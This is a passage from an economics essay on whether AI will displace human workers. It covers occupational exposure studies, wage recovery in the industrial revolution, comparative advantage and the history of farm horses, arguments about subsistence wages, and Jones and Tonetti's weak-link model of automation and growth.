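They needed a list of the tasks in each occupation, but official American descriptions only begin in 1939. So they had a language model search the web and list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, about fourteen per occupation. Another model summarised what was new in each patent. Software then turned each task and summary into a string of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. A task counts as exposed to a patent if the two are more alike than 95 per cent of all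 task-patent pairs. An occupation's exposure is the average exposure of its tasks. For example, patents for automatic telephone exchanges match the work of telephone operators, and a patent for a calculating machine matches an accountant's task of preparing financial statements.

Occupations that were more exposed to new technology grew more slowly. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with employment growth 11 to 13 percentage points lower over a decade. This is a sizeable effect, but occupations' growth rates vary far more than that for other reasons. For the same average exposure, occupations did better if the technology affected only a few of their tasks, because workers could then spend more time on the others. For example, software that files an academic's expenses leaves more time for research. The automatic telephone exchange did the operator's whole job, and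 AGI would do the same in every occupation.

The results differ by type of task.

| Tasks that the technology affected | Before the computer era | After the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Fewer jobs | Fewer jobs |
| Cognitive | More jobs | Fewer jobs |
| Interpersonal | No clear link | No clear link |

DeLong's account predicts the change in the second row. Calculating machines made accountants more useful, while later software did part of their job. The change began about sixty years ago, so machines have been replacing some mental work for decades without making most people unnecessary. Over the whole period, technology shifted employment towards occupations that require more education and pay more.

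The last row fits DeLong's remark about smiles, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Few inventions since 1850 have resembled interpersonal tasks, so there has been little chance to see what happens when machines can do them. A chatbot that can comfort a patient or calm an angry customer would be new.

The method has other limits. Nobody can compare the language model's task lists for the nineteenth century with official ones, though its later lists match the official descriptions fairly well. The results for 1880 to 1920 are also weak, perhaps because the census kept changing its definitions of occupations. Most importantly, the study measures only how occupations grew relative to one another. If technology had cut employment by a tenth in every occupation, the method would have found no effect.

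The same limit applies to what Schmidt and colleagues predict for AI. They expect AI to partly reverse twentieth-century trends by shifting demand towards occupations that need less education, pay less and employ more men. This assumes that AI mainly automates cognitive tasks that require little experience, as earlier machines automated manual ones. A bricklayer would then gain relative to an office worker, but the bricklayer's pay could still fall if enough office workers took up bricklaying. The prediction covers only the medium run, and it would not hold for long if AI also led to capable robots.

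### Whether wages would recover a second time

The industrial revolution is good evidence about partial automation. It shows that pay in an occupation can rise steeply and then collapse, and that average living standards can stagnate for decades while output grows. Whether it also shows that workers would be better off in the end depends on why British wages recovered.

Allen argues that wages eventually rose because capital caught up with technology. In his model, the new inventions in effect multiplied the workforce, which then needed more equipment, housing and roads. Britain could not easily use labour in place of capital (he puts the elasticity of substitution in 1810 at about 0.2), so capital became scarce, profits rose and wages stalled. But capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing, so higher profits paid for more capital. By the middle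 of the nineteenth century there was enough capital, and wages began to rise with output.

Saving raised wages because looms and railways needed people to run them. Korinek and Suh's scenarios suggest that saving could raise wages again while AI does only part of the work, but not under full automation.

Population growth also held wages back. When Allen removes it from his simulation, wages almost keep up with output from the start. Bouscasse and colleagues blame it too, though in their model the extra people lacked land more than capital. Crafts notes that the population grew by 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate the earlier economy could have sustained without wages falling. No rich country has a comparable baby boom today. But a machine that can do a person's job adds to the supply of labour much as another person would, and computing capacity is growing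 far faster than any population.

Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to new tasks and to political power. They argue that after about 1850 railways, heavy industry and standardised parts created new tasks in maintenance, design and clerical work. Workers also gained more power to claim a share of the proceeds. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, but later in the century more men could vote and trade unions could negotiate pay. They believe societies can choose what kind of technology to develop, and that AI could help people solve problems instead of replacing them.

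These causes could work again, but only while employers need people. New tasks support wages if people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and a strike is a threat only if nobody else can do the job. The Victorians also never had to turn down a machine that could do everything. An engineer in 1850 who wanted the accounts kept had to hire a clerk, but a firm choosing between AI that assists its clerks and AI that replaces them may find that replacing them costs less. Steering technology towards helping workers would then require the kind of collective restraint that is unlikely according to the third premise of the displacement argument.

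Workers also benefited when production became less dependent on land. While land was the main limit on growth, a larger population pushed rents up and wages down. As coal and capital loosened that limit, growth came to depend more on labour, which ordinary people could supply. If machines replaced labour, growth would depend on whatever the machines still needed, such as energy, minerals and perhaps land again. Most people own very little of these.

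## The objection from comparative advantage, and the example of horses

If growth came to depend on energy, minerals and land, people who own only their labour would have to trade it for what they need. Many economists think people could always do so, because of the principle of comparative advantage, which Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. In his example, Portugal makes both wine and cloth with less labour than England, but its advantage is greater in wine. Portugal therefore does better by making wine and buying English cloth than by making both, and England gains too. Simon applied the same reasoning to computers in 1960, and Mokyr and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the principle "strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful tasks to perform".

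### Contracts and care visits

The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day do everything better than people, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. He starts with an investor who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. Compute will always limit AI in the same way that time limits the investor. However many chips the world makes, the number is finite at any moment, so their owners have to choose what to use them for.

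Smith imagines an amount of compute that could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. But moving the compute from engineering to medicine would lose $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human doctor still sees the patient.

This explains why the doctor has a job, but not how much the job pays. Suppose an hour of machine time yields either 100 contracts or 20 care visits, while an hour of a person's time yields one contract or one visit. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five contracts for each visit and a person gives up only one, so the person should do the visits. Each visit the person does frees a twentieth of a machine-hour, enough to write five contracts.

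If a machine-hour rents for $200, a care agency will pay a person up to $10 a visit, because a machine would do the visit for that much. If a machine-hour rents for $2, the agency will pay at most 10 cents. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, and it guarantees both sides some gain from the trade. But the size of the wage depends on how much machine time the person saves and what that time is worth, as in Restrepo's model. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's pay.

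A wage of 10 cents an hour would not always mean poverty. If machines made everything the carer bought, and prices fell as far as the rent had, 10 cents would buy what $10 bought before. The danger comes from goods whose prices don't fall with the rent. If food and shelter still cost $20 a day, the carer would have to work 200 hours a day to pay for them, instead of two hours at the old wage of $10 an hour.

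Pay can also fall because machines improve unevenly. Suppose better robots raise the machine's output from 20 care visits an hour to 200, while it still writes 100 contracts. The person's comparative advantage moves to contracts, each of which saves a hundredth of a machine-hour. If the machine still rents for $200 an hour, the most the person can earn drops from $10 an hour to $2, and they must learn a new occupation to earn even that. Smith also worries about such reversals. For example, AI might take over medicine for ten years and then become too valuable elsewhere to spend on patients, by which time the medical schools would have declined.

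Readers often tell Smith that compute will become too cheap for any of this to matter. He replies that more AI makes society richer, that the extra spending raises the value of AI's best uses, and that the cost of diverting AI from those uses therefore rises without limit. Compute will always have some other use, so its rent will stay above zero, but it doesn't follow that the rent will keep rising. The rent depends on the least valuable job that machines are still given, and as machines multiply they move on to less valuable jobs, unless new inventions, equipment or wants supply better ones. Smith accepts Korinek and Suh's result that wages could drop suddenly when machines take over the last tasks, though he expects people to remain employable.

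### How wages could fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy enough food. Someone who will work for nothing can always find a job, so he thinks the important question is whether jobs will pay enough to live on.

Barnett's argument begins with diminishing returns. If an economy adds more of one input while the others stay fixed, each addition produces less than the one before. An AGI that can do any job affects wages much as an extra worker would, and owners could switch on a great many AGIs. Barnett uses the same kind of formula as Bouscasse and colleagues, but counts AGIs as labour along with people. The table applies his formula with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for equipment and 0.1 for land.

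| What grows | Wage afterwards, if it starts at 100 | Rise in productivity that would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, 100-fold | 16 | 6.3-fold |
| Labour and equipment, 100-fold | 63 | 1.6-fold |
| Labour and equipment, a million-fold | 25 | 4-fold |

The first row describes the danger in the short run. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and a long series of permits. AGIs could therefore become plentiful well before the factories and roads that make workers productive. In the longer run equipment can catch up, but the amount of land stays the same, so each worker has less of it.

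AGIs would also speed up invention, which raises productivity. Barnett thinks this could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, and he doubts that physics allows so much growth. Once invention slows, adding more AGIs lowers wages, as population growth did before the industrial revolution.

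In the past, when wages fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGIs would remove this floor on wages, because their owners can profitably add more of them as long as the wage covers the cost of running one. An AGI that never tires might do more work than a person on the same energy, so the wage could settle below the price of a person's food. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

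According to the formula, a shortage of land lowers wages only slowly. With the exponents in the table, wages fall to a tenth of their starting level only after labour and equipment have both grown ten-billion-fold without any gain in productivity, and the Earth has no room for that many factories. A shortage of equipment lowers wages much faster, since a 320-fold increase in labour alone would cut them to a tenth. But each piece of equipment would then earn about thirty times as much as before, so investors would quickly build more. Land could still matter sooner than this, because the formula fixes landowners' share of income at a tenth, and that share would grow if producers could not easily economise on land and energy.

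Other economists are more hopeful. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, their podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell puts the chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today at 70 per cent, and Fradkin puts it at 80 per cent. All these figures are guesses, and they measure different things, since wages could fall a long way and still be above subsistence.

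### Competition for land and energy

Smith and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Smith's argument works only if some limit applies to AI but not to people. Compute is such a limit because human brains and muscles don't use any, whereas energy is something people need too. If owners could make unlimited compute just by using more energy, they might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel, manufactured goods or food.

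The same thing can happen through the price of land. Suppose a field grows $2,000 worth of food a year, and a data-centre company offers $5,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. Farmers will keep growing food there only if the price of food rises to two and a half times its current level. A carer still earning $10 an hour would then be much poorer, even though no machine has taken the job. Smith gives a real example from the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

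Benzell makes a similar objection to Restrepo's proof about total wages. Workers who went to the forest to produce things in the old way might find that the AI had already used the wood.

Smith thinks chips may stay scarce for reasons unrelated to energy. He notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years (Rock's law), while energy prices have changed little. This is weak evidence, because a more expensive factory also produces far more computing power. Computing capacity is also growing so fast that the chip shortage may not last.

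If chips do become plentiful, governments would have to impose the limit. When Smith reposted his essay in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger was AI taking the land and energy that people need, and called for laws to prevent it. He did not go as far as Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a hard cap on data centres. In the care example, restricting data centres would help the carer by keeping both the rent of a machine-hour high and the price of food low. It would also make the existing machines more profitable for their owners, and everyone would go without whatever the unbuilt machines could have produced. If only one country imposed the limit, its data centres might be built abroad, where they would still compete with its workers.

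### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief used horses to show that workers can become unnecessary. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) noted that as tractors spread, harvests stayed about the same while the number of horses fell. Output per horse therefore kept rising even as horses became less worth keeping, so rising output per worker does not prove that workers are becoming more valuable.

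In 1982 Leontief warned that computers were taking over white-collar work and that human labour would probably stop being the main input to production, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). American unemployment passed 10 per cent that year, but *Learning more from horse employment history* notes that it has generally been far lower since. Leontief was wrong about the timing, but the computers of 1982 could not do most jobs, so his comparison with horses had not yet been properly tested.

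Horses had also survived earlier machines. A horse could pull fifty times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, yet canals did not reduce the total demand for horses, because people sent far more goods. Railways ruined the long-distance coaches. Of the twenty-nine that ran daily between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, only one was left by 1833. But horses were still needed to carry passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the number working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

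The petrol engine ended this growth. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The table combines that paper's estimates of farm horsepower with counts of animals, mostly from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

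| | 1920 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules on American farms | 26 million | 14.5 million | 7.8 million | about 3 million |
| Tractors' share of farm pulling power | 11% | 65% | 88% | 97% |

Comparative advantage did not keep horses employed, and *Learning more from horse employment history* uses an example to explain why. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the tractor gives up ten ton-miles and the horse only five, so the horse should plough. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles.

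Suppose the farmer earns 10 cents a ton-mile and a horse costs 70 cents a day to keep. A horse that hauls ten ton-miles a day brings in a dollar, so the farmer keeps it. If competition from lorries cuts the price of haulage to 5 cents, the horse brings in only 50 cents and the farmer gives it up, although its comparative advantage in ploughing has not changed. A passage quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* makes the same point about English horses. There was always a wage at which they could all have gone on working, but it would not have paid for their feed.

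The price of hay in the United States halved between 1910 and 1930, which should have helped horses to compete, but feed was only part of the cost of keeping them. Horses also needed stabling, veterinary care and a good deal of the farmer's time. According to Olmstead and Rhode, by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 940 million hours a year in the fields compared with 1917–21, and another 760 million in looking after animals. Feeding horses and mules also took the crops from 93 million acres in 1915. By 1960 it took the crops from only 5 million, and farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people.

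Falling prices slowed the replacement of horses. The real price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, which made horses worth keeping for longer. Prices fell even where few farms had tractors. In Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee, only 1.3 per cent of farms had one in 1925, but horses there cost half as much as in 1920, because northern farms and cities no longer needed theirs. Workers in a region that has adopted little AI could similarly lose pay if displaced workers from elsewhere competed for their jobs.

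Leontief thought that a drastic wage cut would hold back the adoption of labour-saving machines for a time, but that the machines would keep improving and their adoption would resume. *Jobs threatened by machines (2016)*, a newspaper column about his argument, compares this to cutting a horse's ration of oats, which might have delayed the tractor but could not have stopped it.

### How people differ from horses

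Unlike horses, people can own property. A horse that did not earn its keep depended on its owner's kindness, but a person with savings or a pension can live on a very low wage or none. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off in this way even as wages collapse. Owning property would protect their living standards but would not raise the value of their work.

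Leontief added that human beings are not horses, because "they can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote". He wanted governments to shorten the working week and top up workers' incomes. Smith expects most governments to tax the owners of AI or restrict its energy use rather than let people starve. This seems right for democracies, at least while voters keep their power. But voters could raise wages only by limiting the machines or requiring employers to hire people.

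People can do many kinds of work, and for comparative advantage this is their most important difference from horses, which could do little except pull and carry. When railways took over long journeys, horses moved to short ones, but motor vehicles eventually did both. Even so, replacing horses took decades. Early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops, and in 1940 more than half of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. People have far more jobs to move to, so replacing them should take longer. But AGI by definition can do all of those jobs, so this advantage may last only until AGI arrives.

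People can also use better tools, some of which could come from AI. *Learning more from horse employment history* considers, in its comments, an economy where investors can put their money either into equipment for workers or into production that needs no workers. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages fall unless that part improves at least a third as fast as the automated part. If the automated part improved by 10 per cent a year and the other by 2 per cent, wages would fall by about 2 per cent a year as investors stopped buying equipment for workers, even without a shortage of land. Governments and firms could therefore aim for tools that raise workers' productivity fast enough to keep wages from falling.

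People would be worse off than horses in one respect, because the number of workers would fall more slowly. Horse numbers fell mainly because farmers bred fewer of them. Olmstead and Rhode compare the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing one, and find that a lasting 10 per cent fall in this ratio cut the number of foals relative to adult animals by 7 to 9 per cent. By about 1930, breeders were producing only half the foals needed to maintain the population. Because fewer horses competed for the remaining work, each was worth more than it would otherwise have been. Parents don't have children as an investment in this way, and a fall in births would take about twenty years to reduce the workforce. If demand for human labour dropped quickly, almost all of the adjustment would have to come through lower pay or fewer hours.

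### How much of the objection survives

Comparative advantage does not guarantee people a living, as the history of horses shows. A weaker version of Smith's argument is more plausible. People could earn good wages from work that AI does better, provided that machine time stays valuable, that human work saves enough of it, and that demand from machines doesn't raise the price of food, energy and land too far. These conditions might hold for a long time if chips remain scarce, and governments could help maintain them by limiting how much land and energy data centres use.

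This version weakens the second premise of the displacement argument, that machines will cost less than the pay a worker needs, because a machine that could be doing more valuable work is expensive to hire. It is a weaker answer to the conclusion that most people will stop contributing much to production. If a company has a thousand machines like the one in the care example, an hour of a carer's work adds as much as running them all for another fifth of a second. The carer might earn a comfortable living from that hour, but the company would lose very little output if the carer stayed at home. People would remain important to production only if there were some work that machines could not do and the rest of the economy depended on it.

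## The objection that tasks left to people will hold the economy back

The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks such work exists and will last for decades. He calls the tasks that limit total output "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after its rubber seals, called O-rings, stiffened in the cold and leaked, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Jones (2026) applies the idea to computing in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but the owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide what to compute.

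If he is right, machines could learn to do nearly every job without making most people unnecessary. The people doing the remaining tasks would earn more as everything else became cheaper. The economy would also grow slowly, because output could not grow much faster than the amount of work they did.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a formula that combines tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If Y₁ is the amount of the first task and a₁ its weight, and so on for the other tasks, output is

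Y = (a₁Y₁^ρ + a₂Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so a task that machines do in unlimited amounts adds nothing to the sum in the brackets. The other tasks still add something, and they keep output finite. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …).

Suppose a report takes 100 hours to write, two of them spent typing. A machine that types instantly cuts the total to 98 hours, so the same team can write 100/98 times as many reports, or about 2 per cent more. By the same arithmetic, if tasks that account for a share *s* of national income become free and unlimited, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American income, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 per cent. If cognitive work accounts for a third of income, making all of it free would raise output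 by 50 per cent.

For other elasticities, the multiplier is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Share of income earned by the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The results depend heavily on σ. If σ is one or more, making even a single task free would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ is low because estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are mostly below one, and those estimates include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. The elasticity between the tasks themselves should therefore be lower still. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 in their March 2026 draft. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*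 (2026) reports a calculation from the published version of Jones's essay in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by only 19 per cent. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

### Baumol's cost effect

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why live music and teaching keep getting more expensive. Performing a string quartet still takes four musicians as long as it did in Beethoven's day. But their pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they would find other jobs. Work whose productivity hardly grows therefore takes up a growing share of spending, an effect economists often call Baumol's cost disease.

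This is good news for the people who do the work. Suppose there are two tasks, one done by machines and one by people. Each initially accounts for half of all income, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. The table shows what happens as the machines improve.

| Productivity of the machines | Output | Labour share | Wage, if it starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100 |
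| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 331 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 392 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 100% | 400 |

Output only doubles, however good the machines become, but the wage quadruples and workers end up with all the income. In Trammell's small model, where machines can produce everything alone, better machines instead lower labour's share of income.

Computers have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of income in American private business peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 per cent. Computing power has grown enormously, but its price has fallen faster. The data were published in 2024, before much of the recent spending on AI data centres, so the share may have risen again.

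The effect also occurs within a single job. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so a machine that reads scans makes the rest of their work more valuable. He expects Uber drivers to do worse, because a self-driving car does their whole job.

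Across the whole economy, labour's share has not risen towards 100 per cent, because firms keep automating new tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones asked in 2019 how automation could continue alongside steady growth and a steady capital share. One possibility is that automation gives machines more tasks while Baumol's effect reduces what each of those tasks earns, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

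### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to explain American growth since 1950. They find that the switch from workers to machines itself contributed nothing, because a firm automates a task when the machine costs the same as the worker, which saves no money. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving while people doing the same task barely improve. A graduate today without a computer, for example, is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

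Their equation for productivity growth, meaning growth that extra capital and labour do not explain, has two parts:

Productivity growth = improvement common to all tasks + capital share × machines' lead over people.

The "lead" is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. Productivity in private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the common improvement was at most −0.1 per cent a year. With an average capital share of 35 per cent, the lead must therefore have been at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

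To separate the two parts, they needed to know how quickly firms had automated tasks, which official statistics do not record. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do and had been doing since the start of the period, and then to estimate what percentage of each task firms had automated by various dates. The answers imply that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year, on average, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

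Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The services of those machines would have become so cheap that capital earned almost nothing, and improving the machines further would hardly have raised output.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and their result depends heavily on it. If firms automated tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which leaves very little of the 87 per cent. The result also depends on the elasticity, less heavily but still considerably. At 0.1 the lost growth is 57 per cent, and at 0.5 it is 134 per cent, meaning productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation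 and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, put automation's contribution to past growth at "around half". It seems safe to conclude that automation mattered a lot, but not to rely on any particular percentage.

### Two simulations of the future

To study future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output, and higher output pays for more research. They call this loop a flywheel. It speeds up growth, while the tasks that people still do slow growth down.

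In one simulation, machines keep improving at the rate seen in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075 in the March 2026 version, and to about 2.6 per cent in the slides Jones presented in May. In the May version, average income by about 2100 is only 38 per cent higher than it would have been with steady growth of 2 per cent a year.

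In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. In the March version, growth reaches nearly 10 per cent a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks must stay with people. Income cannot be infinite in reality, so some limit missing from the model would have to stop the explosion. In the May version, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. By about 2050, average income is more than twenty times what the old trend would have given, compared with about seven times in the March version.

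What happens to workers depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three assumptions about them.

| What happens to the last tasks | Growth in the long run | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | Explodes | 0% |
| People do an ever smaller fraction, which never reaches zero | Rises far above 2%, and explodes in the faster simulation | About 62% |
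| People always do about 3% of tasks | Falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve | 100% |

The most surprising result is in the middle row, where people do almost none of the tasks but still receive 62 per cent of income, because Baumol's effect raises the pay for the remaining tasks about as fast as automation takes tasks away. Wages would then grow with output even during an explosion, so very fast growth does not by itself imply displacement.

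In the slower simulation, growth follows nearly the same path for about 75 years under all three assumptions, so nobody could tell from growth figures during that time whether labour would eventually receive all of the income or none of it.

The forecasts have changed as much as the estimates of past growth. Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 in their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, and warned that the numbers would "definitely change". The slides' single simulation put average income at about 2.4 times its trend by 2100, compared with about 1.4 times in the slower simulation in May.

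Growth might not speed up. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and the internet spread. Jones thinks such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same for a while longer. But he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

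Coey's main complaint in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) is that the model contains little that is specific to AI. In the simulations, each new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey expects inventors to aim at the bottlenecks instead, because that is more profitable. Baumol's effect strengthens this point, since the tasks left to people take up a growing share of national income as everything else gets cheaper. A machine that could do those tasks would therefore be worth a large part of the economy.

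A large reward for automating a task does not make the task easy to automate. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since DARPA, the American military research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005, even though the market for driving is huge. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers probably shift their effort towards tasks they can automate, but leave this out of their simulations.

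Coey also objects that the model treats all ideas as a single stock, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves anything else. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that something like this has begun. Jones and Tonetti do allow machines to take over research, so the model includes part of the feedback, but it omits the possibility of one field advancing much faster than the rest. By their calculations, that would add little to output while AI's progress stayed within software, but it could matter a great deal if better AI soon learned the tasks that people still do.

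The third objection is that estimates based on past data may not hold once AI does research. Jones and Tonetti assume, based on earlier evidence, that ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Coey suspects that AI will make them easier to find by helping scientists retrieve and combine earlier work. In the middle case in the table above, growth explodes if Φ, which measures how strongly each round of ideas feeds the next, is above one. Φ is 0.95 in the slower simulation, and weakening the drag from ideas getting harder to find by just over 5 per cent would push it above one.

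The explosion could still be a very long way off. According to a rough formula in their appendix, it is 1/((Φ − 1) × g) years away, where *g* is the current growth rate. If AI weakened the drag by a sixth, Φ would be 1.14, and with growth of 2 per cent the explosion would be about 350 years away. For it to happen within 25 years at the same growth rate, Φ would have to be at least 3. Even the computer-industry simulation, which starts with faster growth, has a Φ of only 2.06. Unless AI changes research drastically, Coey's objection therefore matters more for where the economy ends up than for how soon it gets there.

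Coey suggests adding "digital workers", whose number would grow with investment in AI, to Jones and Tonetti's model. But in that model, a machine that can do a task is already a perfect substitute for the person doing it. Digital workers would make a big difference only if they could do the tasks that the model leaves to people, so their effect depends mainly on when machines learn those tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones mainly about that date. It predicts that general-purpose robots will do physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. It argues that the elasticity between tasks doesn't matter much once people are no longer the weak links. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely reflect a recent change in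 what AI can learn.

The computer-industry simulation is their best answer to the objection that AI breaks with the past. They treat the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture of the two. Growth of 30 per cent by 2040 is well outside that range.

### Physical work

Physical tasks have proved unexpectedly hard to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that machines tend to be good at things people find difficult, such as chess, and bad at things people find easy, such as walking. Natural selection improved human movement and vision over millions of years, but it did not select for skill at chess. AI might therefore take over most cognitive work long before it can do physical jobs such as rewiring an old house.

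This would not necessarily be good for physical workers. The 50 per cent gain from free cognitive work assumes that nothing else changes, but the former office workers would presumably look for other jobs. Suppose that cognitive work, physical work and existing machinery each earn a third of income, and that half of all workers do each kind of work. The table shows what happens when AI makes cognitive work free, with the wage of physical workers starting at 100.

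| | Output (σ = 0.5) | Wage (σ = 0.5) | Output (σ = 0.3) | Wage (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Office workers find no other work | 1.5 | 225 | 1.19 | 178 |
| They all move into physical work | 2 | 100 | 1.48 | 37 |
| They all move, and the amount of machinery doubles | 3 | 225 | 2.38 | 178 |

Builders gain a lot if the office workers stay out of work. If the office workers all retrain as builders, output is higher, but the extra competition cancels the builders' gain at an elasticity of 0.5 and cuts their wage by nearly two thirds at 0.3. Twice as many builders then share the same diggers and vans, and this shortage of equipment matters more at the lower elasticity, where tasks are harder to substitute for one another. Pay recovers once investors have built more equipment. A bottleneck therefore protects workers only if there are not too many of them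 for the available equipment, as the handloom weavers found when so many people took up weaving.

How long physical work remains a bottleneck depends on how quickly robots improve. Bayesian Investor argues that robots can already learn about as well as people, and that further progress mainly requires ordinary hardware engineering and more computing power and data. On this view, training a robot for each new job may be expensive, but it needs no new insight.

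The obvious objection is that robots' hands are too clumsy. Bayesian Investor replies that software is starting to make up for the limits of the hardware, and cites two robot-learning projects, ALOHA Unleashed and π0. The latter is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and written instructions and produces movements. In principle, a robot running such a model could start a new job from an instruction, without a new program.

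Systems like these make general-purpose robots more plausible, but a robot that can do a delicate task in a demonstration may still be too unreliable to replace a worker. A factory robot that handled 500 parts in a shift and failed with 4 per cent of them would need help 20 times, so someone would have to be there. Working unsupervised in people's houses would be harder still, because every house is different and a mistake with the wiring could start a fire.

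### A delay, unless an essential task always needs people

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. These tasks are hard to automate, but the examples don't show that machines could never do them. If machines eventually learn them all, the first row of the simulation table applies and labour's share falls to zero. The bottleneck would have delayed displacement, perhaps by a lifetime, and raised pay in the meantime. Workers would then lose the premium for their scarce skills, as they do in Restrepo's model when machines learn the last task a worker can do.

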